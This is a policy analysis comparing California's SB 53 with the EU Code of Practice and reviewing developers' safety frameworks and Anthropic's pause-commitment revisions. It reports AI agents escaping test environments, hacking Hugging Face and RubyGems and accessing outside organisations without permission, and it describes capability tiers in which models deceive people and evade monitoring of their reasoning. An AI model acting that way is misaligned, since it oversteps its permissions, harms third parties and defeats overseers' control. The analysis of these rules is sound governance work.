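| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 before the late amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test, besides computing power | Training cost above $100 million | Annual revenue above $100 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
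| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can update the definitions | A state agency, with a new board's approval | The attorney general | The Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

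The same amendments added the good-faith exception and moved risk assessments for in-house models out of public view. The final law also leaves out other parts of SB 1047, including the attorney general's access to unredacted protocols and a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

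SB 53 is stricter than its predecessor, SB 1047, in one way: a developer can be fined even if its violation causes no harm or imminent threat to public safety. SB 1047's percentage fines were larger but would have applied only where a violation caused one or the other. However, SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general seek a court order against any violation, which SB 53 does not.

It is unclear who asked for each cut. Wiener's office told San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but would not give details. Anthropic, one of the companies the law would bind, provided technical assistance and supported the bill.

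### The case for and against the design

In its letter to the Assembly committee, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Disclosure rules are more flexible, which matters because methods of testing AI models change quickly, and a threshold written into a statute in 2025 could have been out of date within a year. Anthropic also argued that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". This argument is weaker than it seems, because SB 53 allows a developer to dial back its safety programme as long as it says so and gives a reason, although the law does make it harder to do this quietly.

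The other main defence of SB 53, made in the Carnegie Endowment's report on the law, is that it generates evidence for later rules. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, made the same case to San Francisco Public Press, arguing that "we don't really know what the harms are going to be". In a statement included in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the leaders of the working group similarly welcomed the law as moving the state "towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify", a more modest claim than saying it fulfils them.

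Critics of SB 53 mainly object that describing safety measures does not ensure safety. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and concluded that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It rated the law "partial" on three principles, "vague" on five and "absent" on two, citing the lack of a release ban, a mandatory audit and a dedicated regulator. The ratings are a little unfair, since the law also lost marks for omitting rules on training data, which it was never meant to cover. The law also does more than require disclosure, because its adherence duty binds developers to their stated intentions until they change them. But the critics' central point is sound, since a developer that intends to do little about safety can comply by disclosing that intention and following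 it.

Some in the technology industry think the law already goes too far. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told reporters that it made a mistake by "regulating how the technology is developed", which risked squeezing out start-ups and entrenching the largest companies. The revenue test weakens this objection, since a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need a framework.

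The argument from evidence is the best one for SB 53, but the late amendments damaged it. Developers decide what to test, may redact what they publish and no longer face an audit of the results. Bommasani and colleagues had anticipated the worry that disclosure would become an end in itself, which some scholars call "transparency washing". They answered that journalists, researchers and civil society could use public information to hold companies to account, and they proposed a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it. SB 53 provides some of this, with yearly state reports on incidents and whistleblowing from 2027 and yearly advice on whether to update the law's definitions. It does not assign any state office to read the frameworks and judge whether they are good enough.

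## The EU Code of Practice: self-set risk tiers under a regulator

In the European Union, unlike in California, a regulator has the job of judging whether a developer's framework is good enough. The regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice send it their frameworks without redactions. As in California, they set their own thresholds, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers. But they must justify those tiers to the AI Office, which can test the model, order changes and impose fines far larger than SB 53's.

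### What binds and what is voluntary

Article 55 of the AI Act sets the binding duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The rules currently cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). That is a tenth of SB 53's computing threshold, and the Act has no revenue test.

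Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention safety frameworks. The duty to write one appears in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which nine independent experts drafted. Signing the Code is voluntary. Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, allows a provider to rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

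According to the European Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code get less paperwork and more legal certainty. They can still be found in breach of the Act, because following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

The duty to follow the framework is therefore less direct than in California. Signatories to the Code promise to implement their frameworks, and a company that fails to do so loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act. But the Commission could fine it only for breaching the Act, and the company could argue that it had met Article 55 in some other way.

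### From a list of risks to a release decision

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or to cause such accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

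A developer must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. SB 53 has no counterpart to the Code's manipulation category. The Code, unlike SB 53, sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage for a risk to be covered.

For each risk, the signatory tests the model, works out how it could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

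The signatory then compares the results with its tiers. For the four listed risks, tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory whose model reaches the top tier must therefore add a higher one. The framework must outline the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when the signatory will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far.

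Signatories must also build in a safety margin. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 60 per cent on a virology test, and the developer suspects that a determined user could get more out of the model than its testers did. The developer might then treat 50 per cent as reaching the tier. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and to allow for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail, but does not specify a size.

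Under the Code's strictest rule, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model. Like the similar Seoul promise, the rule has no exception for a company whose competitors have gone ahead without equivalent safeguards.

The weakness is that signatories decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They can also update their frameworks whenever they consider it appropriate, without the AI Office's approval. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that letting companies set their own limits matters less than it seems, because they must define their criteria in advance and so cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. The Code doesn't clearly rule this out. It requires a company to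 approve its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but it's unclear whether this covers later amendments.

The requirement that frameworks be "state of the art" is a better safeguard against leniency. The Code defines the term as going beyond best practice (the methods that providers of such models accept as the best available). If one company develops a better test for biological risk, the AI Office can ask the others why they don't use it. But the standard could also weaken, since the Office would find it harder to insist on a practice that every leading developer had dropped.

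### What the AI Office receives

A signatory must give the AI Office its full framework, and every update to it, within five business days of approving them. Each update must include a changelog describing what changed and why. At least once a year, the signatory must also assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the signatory has followed it, including "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence".

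By the day it releases a model, the company must also give the Office a Model Report. The report must contain a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, and all the relevant test results. For each test, the company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that officials can interpret the results themselves. Only national security law justifies redactions. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The company must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months.

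Under these duties, the developer in the California example could probably still raise its biological threshold. But it would have to send the AI Office its argument for releasing the model without the promised filter at about the time of the May release, rather than up to a month later.

The developer's excuse that competitors' models already gave the same help would also be less useful. A signatory may consider other models when it analyses a risk. The Code allows a lighter procedure for a model that is no riskier than an existing one, but only if the company has detailed knowledge of the existing model. If another company made that model, this includes access to its parameters, which a signatory would not have for a competitor's closed model. The AI Office could reject the excuse and require safeguards, although perhaps only after the model was in use.

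### What must be public

The Code requires much less publication than SB 53 does. A signatory must publish a summary of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The Code does not explain when publication is "necessary". A company that doesn't want to publish could reasonably argue that it can assess its own risks without telling the public anything, and that the AI Office already has the full text. A broader reading is probably better, because outside researchers who read a summary may notice a risk that the company missed, and the Code tells signatories to interpret its terms in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk.

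A further exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that has been through the full process, or one on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, provided there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score about the same or lower on relevant benchmarks and pose no materially different danger. A company whose models all qualify need not publish a summary of its framework. Developers at the frontier could not rely on this exemption for long, because each new flagship model is meant to outperform the last, but a company some way behind them might.

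The Code does not require companies to publish their incident reports, full changelogs or yearly assessments of whether they followed their frameworks. An outsider would need these documents to judge durability and adherence. California's publication duty fills part of the gap for the few companies that SB 53 also covers. That duty helps less with Mistral, a signatory that had published no framework by June 2026, although it may have sent one to the AI Office.

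### Discretion under the two regimes

| Question | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks must the framework cover? | Catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it | Four listed risks, plus others the developer identifies |
| Who sets the thresholds? | The developer | The developer, using measurable tiers that it must justify |
| Must there be a safety margin? | No | Yes, but the developer chooses its size |
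| Must the developer hold back a model? | Only if its own framework requires it | Yes, if it judges the risk unacceptable |
| Must it use outside testers? | No, it need only describe its approach | Yes, with exceptions |
| What must it do when it changes the framework? | Publish the new text and a reason within 30 days | Send the full text and reasons to the AI Office within five business days |
| Does an official receive the unredacted text? | No | Yes |
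| What does the public see? | The framework, with redactions | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate risk |

The Code leaves developers less freedom on every point except publication. On thresholds, though, the difference depends almost entirely on the AI Office, because a lenient tier with a plausible justification satisfies the Code until an official disputes it.

### Who signed

The Commission's page lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta had not signed any of it by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are also not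 on the list.

The total is a poor measure of acceptance of the safety chapter, which matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Of the five companies expected to fall under SB 53, all but Meta accepted the chapter, as did nine of the twenty Seoul signatories.

Article 55 still applies to Meta, although it did not sign the Code. Meta has to prove compliance another way and will probably face more questions from the AI Office. An objection to the copyright chapter cannot fully explain its decision, because it could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. Meta had written its own framework after the Seoul summit, yet it declined a Code that would have let it keep choosing its own thresholds. This is slight evidence that letting companies choose their own commitments may not attract reluctant ones.

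### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties did. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, however, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

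The Office can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the California example, with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $60 million, sixty times SB 53's limit for a single violation.

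It is less certain whether the Office has enough staff to use these powers. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff to the Office, subject to the 2027 budget. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

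The Office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent providers formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reports that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the questions concerned how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the recipients. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

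In October, Virkkunen said publicly that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and links the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office reportedly found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests Virkkunen described may be the August ones, since the topics are the same.

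The duty to report incidents has already proved hard to apply. In May 2026, OpenAI's systems infiltrated RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

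*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (Euractiv) reports a Commission spokesperson's confirmation that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. Whether OpenAI broke that rule depends on when it learned of its systems' role and whether the incident was serious enough, a threshold the Act does not clearly define. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that similar incidents in the future may not be.

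All these incidents involved models in testing or training, and lawyers disagree about what powers the AI Office has before a model is released. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quotes the Commission's view that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places a product on the market.

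The Commission has the better argument about duties, at least for signatories, because the Code explicitly covers development before release. Gori's argument is stronger on remedies, because an order to withdraw a model from the market achieves little if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut the model down and was using another one. He suggested that regulators check whether companies keep their promises under the Code, and clarify what they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the problem is fixed.

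By the start of December 2026, the Commission had not announced any finding that a developer had broken the rules on general-purpose models, or any corrective order or fine. This does not show that the AI Office is unwilling to act, because four months is a short time for a regulator to gather evidence and hear a company's defence. It also does not show that companies have complied, because their Model Reports and their answers to the Office are confidential.

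The Commission faces outside pressure both to enforce the rules and to hold back. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups urged it to use its powers early, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump had warned that it would pay "a very big price".

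The requests so far also have not tested the Code's central feature, which is that developers set their own risk tiers. Virkkunen's list covers security, outside evaluation and monitoring, where the Code is fairly specific about what companies must do. She did not mention where developers had set their tiers or how they had decided that a risk was acceptable. The AI Office may have asked about this in private, but it has not publicly challenged any company's tiers.

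## The frameworks companies wrote to comply with the laws

The AI Office does not publish the full frameworks it receives, so the best public evidence of what the laws produced is the frameworks companies posted themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a new framework to satisfy a law and kept their older policy as a voluntary one. The other large developers each seem to have stayed with a single document.

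### Who wrote one document and who wrote two

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

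OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI (2026) called its existing Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and said the new framework applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations.

SB 53 requires developers to follow only the framework they publish under the law. If Anthropic or OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, the attorney general would struggle to show a breach of that duty. The company could still break the law's ban on misleading statements, for instance by telling the public it was following the policy when it wasn't.

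Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with related documents, for *Silent Revision*, a study of how frameworks change. The table shows what the collection contained for seven of the developers in September 2026, with the date of each one's latest version.

| Company | Company policy | Separate compliance document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Frontier Compliance Framework (July 2026) |
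| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
| xAI | None; the compliance document replaced it | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (June 2026) |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | None listed |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) | None listed |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (February 2026) | None listed |
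| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | None listed |

Zhu could list only public documents. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the EU Code, so each should also have sent the AI Office a framework that outsiders cannot see. Amazon and Microsoft may not have had to publish anything under SB 53, since they were not among the five companies expected to fall under it. At first, it was unclear which of even those five had to comply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded the law's computing threshold.

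Meta said it would not sign the Code, so it has no reason to follow the Code's format. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its SB 53 framework in California, but in the EU it is only the public summary of a Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI must send to the AI Office in full. EU officials should therefore have details that California's attorney general lacks. OpenAI's duty under SB 53 to follow its framework covers only the public text.

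OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by what they can do. These are the tiers for cyber offence and loss of control, in plain words.

| Tier | Cyber offence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model helps no more than public sources do, or gives useful technical help with attacks that use known methods. | The model completes complex tasks with many steps, but not as well as an expert. It deceives people only in narrow situations where testers prompt it to. |
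| 2 | The model lets a small group attack on a much larger scale, for example by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically. | The model roughly matches an expert on long, complex work. It can reliably escape detection by several methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. |
| 3 | Without human help, the model finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them, or it invents and carries out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. | The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. It is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. |

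OpenAI reused its Preparedness Framework's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons almost word for word, renaming "High" as tier 2 and "Critical" as tier 3. It defined no equivalent tiers for nuclear and radiological weapons, arguing that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

### Where OpenAI kept its discretion

Under this framework, reaching a tier does not trigger any particular safeguard. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations, and if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, it promises not to deploy the model until further measures "sufficiently minimize" that risk. But OpenAI does not define an acceptable level, so it could release even a tier 3 model if it judged the remaining risk acceptable. The Preparedness Framework also leaves OpenAI to judge what is sufficient, but it requires safeguards before the release of any model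 that reaches the "High" threshold.

The EU Code requires frameworks to outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the company will reach the next tier. OpenAI's public text also lacks both, although the version it sent to the AI Office may contain them. METR (2025) published a template framework, based mainly on the Code, that has a section for the timing estimates.

OpenAI also has wide discretion in deciding whether a model has reached a tier. It sets the relevant test scores in advance but does not publish them in the framework. A low score can rule out a tier, but a high score does not establish that the model has reached it. The final decision "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

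This approach is reasonable because a test can only approximate what a model would do in a real attack. OpenAI also says that it treats the result of a one-off test as the minimum a model can do and that, as a precaution, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. But the framework contains no score that an outsider could cite to argue that OpenAI has put a model in the wrong tier.

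The tiers for loss of control are less settled than those for cyber offence. OpenAI calls them "exploratory", except for risks from AI that improves itself, yet none of the three tiers describes self-improvement. The Preparedness Framework has a fairly measurable threshold for self-improvement, based on how much AI speeds up AI research, but OpenAI left this threshold out of the document that the law requires it to follow.

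OpenAI set no usable tiers for harmful manipulation. It argues that monitoring a model after release catches problems such as influence operations better than testing it beforehand. That may well be true, but the Code requires measurable tiers for this risk and makes no exception for risks that are hard to test.

Other passages are worded so loosely that OpenAI could hardly break them. For example, OpenAI says it "may solicit" advice from outside experts. This probably satisfies SB 53, which only requires developers to describe their approach. The framework's coverage of models used in-house is arguably too narrow, however. OpenAI applies the framework to them only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets round oversight. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from in-house use in general, and gives that risk as one example.

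OpenAI's legal function oversees revisions and decides which ones are needed to keep the framework "state-of-the-art", a judgement that is at least as technical as legal. Safety staff and executives can propose changes. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with its reasons within 30 days, which is SB 53's deadline. The public text does not include the EU Code's deadline of five business days for informing the AI Office. OpenAI also promises to assess the framework every year, but its commitment to a plan for correcting any failure to follow the framework applies only under the EU Code.

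### Anthropic's document and its missing versions

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a similar structure, with tiers for each risk and sections on mitigations, protecting model weights and responding to incidents. It also covers more risks than Anthropic's voluntary policy. In July 2026, Anthropic said the policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The compliance framework adds cyber offence, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation.

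These additions are the clearest effect of the laws on Anthropic's written commitments. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, and the EU Code lists manipulation. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced the framework in December. In March 2026 it introduced tiers for manipulation that it called "nascent", so its work on this risk also seems to be at an early stage.

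Anthropic revised the document three times in its first seven months, and each revision changed at least one threshold. The changelog, which Zhu reproduces, records these changes:

- In March 2026, Anthropic revised the tiers in all four risk categories.
- In June, it revised the thresholds for automated research and for new kinds of chemical or biological weapon.
- In July, it revised the threshold for automated research again, to match a change it had made to its voluntary policy 16 days earlier.

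In the changelog, Anthropic gives brief reasons, such as aligning the tiers with "our evolving threat models", but does not state whether any threshold went up or down. Zhu could not check, because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the website that hosts the document. In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 because it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". The law does make companies announce changes, but a reader without a saved copy of the earlier versions cannot tell whether these revisions weakened the framework.

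Anthropic's promise about security audits also ended up in the compliance document, in a much vaguer form. In the 2025 version of its voluntary policy, Anthropic committed to develop plans for auditing its security. It expected these to include independent checks of its risk assessments, an audit of a sample of its security controls and regular testing by well-known experts. Anthropic dropped that passage in February 2026. The closest text Zhu found in the compliance document describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". That wording is enforceable under SB 53, but it omits most of the detail a regulator would need to show that Anthropic had broken the promise.

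### What changed at the other companies

xAI adapted its existing framework with little rewriting. On 30 December 2025 it published a version that it said complied with SB 53, and copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. Compared with the August text, Zhu found nine material changes, of which five were new commitments, three were strengthenings and one was a weakening.

The December version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), sets two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. These limits are much easier to check than OpenAI's tiers, but the second is very lenient, since a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass. Most of xAI's transparency promises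 are also optional, because the framework lists information that xAI "may publish".

In June 2026, xAI replaced the MASK limit with a general promise to judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable, allowing for a margin of security. The wording closely resembles the EU Code's. xAI may have been trying to satisfy the Code, but the new commitment is less measurable, which is the opposite of what the Code asks for.

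Microsoft seems to have weakened a voluntary commitment to match a legal minimum. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the Code both require a yearly review, but neither prevents more frequent ones.

Meta's text grew the most. In April 2026 the company replaced its original framework with one that covers a broader range of risks, and Zhu counted 57 new commitments. The laws may have prompted some of them, but Meta may have needed a fuller framework anyway for its new model, Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the framework together with a safety report on that model.

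Much of what the companies wrote for the laws restated what they already did. Anthropic said much of its compliance document came from practices it had followed for years. This is unsurprising, because stricter state bills failed and those that became law mirror industry practice, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026.

### What the 2026 studies measured

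No published study seems to have scored the compliance documents clause by clause against SB 53 or the Code. The Future of Life Institute compared five companies' frameworks with the Code's measures in November 2025, before Anthropic or OpenAI had published a compliance document. In July 2026, the institute graded safety frameworks in general, but not on whether they meet a law.

Zhu's study comes closest, because it tests whether companies explain their revisions, which both laws address. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and traced 710 commitments, marking each as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or newly added. For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

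In the revisions that companies explained, the explanations did not specifically address 64 per cent of the 392 changes. For about half of those, the company named the type of commitment involved. It did not mention the rest, 30 per cent of all the changes, at all. There was no visible improvement after SB 53 took effect. The rate was 60 per cent in the three revisions made before then and 67 per cent in the five made afterwards, although Zhu rightly draws no causal conclusion from so few. xAI published no explanation for any of its revisions, including the one in June 2026, when SB 53 already required a justification for material changes.

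Zhu also reports that 75 per cent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If these count as strengthenings, the share falls to just under half, but adding a commitment to hold a meeting hardly makes up for losing one to withhold a model.

Another weakness of the study is that Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding and only Zhu checked it. Repeated runs agreed closely on which changes were material, but less closely on whether companies had disclosed them. The results also provide little evidence about documents written purely for compliance, because OpenAI had published only one version of its compliance document and Anthropic's earlier versions were no longer available.

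### Why write two documents?

OpenAI and Anthropic both present the split as a way to separate legal duties from ambitions that go further. One practical reason for it, which OpenAI points out, is that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the laws and does not depend on their computing thresholds. A company might also want to try a demanding new rule without risking a fine if the rule proves unworkable. Anthropic's compliance document covers more risks than its voluntary policy does, which would be odd if the company had wanted to minimize its enforceable commitments, although the laws left it little choice about most of those risks.

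The less flattering explanation is that a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that companies would be accountable for their frameworks' commitments "or face monetary penalties". OpenAI's document fits this explanation better than Anthropic's does. It keeps the biological thresholds but leaves out the measurable threshold for self-improvement and the rule that reaching a threshold triggers safeguards. OpenAI had already made both commitments publicly, so it didn't need to leave them out to separate legal requirements from ambitions.

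However, xAI and Microsoft, which each have a single document, also chose soft or undemanding terms. Legal liability may therefore encourage vague promises whether or not a company splits its framework. The split may even have protected the more detailed policies, since OpenAI might have weakened its Preparedness Framework if the law had required it to follow every line.

SB 53 probably does not require OpenAI to keep its more specific promises, because they are in its Preparedness Framework rather than its compliance document. One possible exception is an appendix to the Preparedness Framework on how OpenAI governs deployment. The compliance document refers readers to it for more detail, so the attorney general could argue that it forms part of the legal framework. Anthropic also has a voluntary policy separate from its compliance document. Within two months of the law taking effect, it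 dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally from that policy, to which SB 53's rules on revisions did not clearly apply.

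## Anthropic's 2026 removal of its commitment to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise that had been central to its Responsible Scaling Policy from the beginning. The first version, published in September 2023, matched levels of model capability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy in its executive summary as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

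### Earlier exceptions and loosening

The commitment always had an exception for what rivals did, and this exception widened over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. This clause was in a footnote, but it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

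Anthropic had also relaxed parts of the policy that it found hard to follow. In October 2024 it admitted to several small lapses, which it still lists in its log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and run tests in one area that were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. The new version increased the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that the three-month interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence.

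Anthropic weakened its framework twice more in 2025. In March, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it, which is plausible. But it relaxed the standard in the same month that it first had to put the standard into effect.

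### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally. They include security that would protect a model's weights from theft by state-backed attackers, roughly level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation.

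The table compares the main clauses and classes each change by its effect on Anthropic's obligations.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, unless a rival goes ahead without them | Anthropic commits to delay only if it has a clear lead or if its close rivals all have strong safeguards | Weakening |
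| Security against state-backed theft | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry | Weakening |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required, but Anthropic may lower them if a rival lacks equivalents | Anthropic will maintain or improve them whatever rivals do | Strengthening |
| Automated AI research | Once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic must make a case that the risks are acceptable | The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and making such a case is a recommendation | Weakening |
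| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered | Weakening |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | A new category | Strengthening |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with public overviews | A public Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only in-house | Strengthening |
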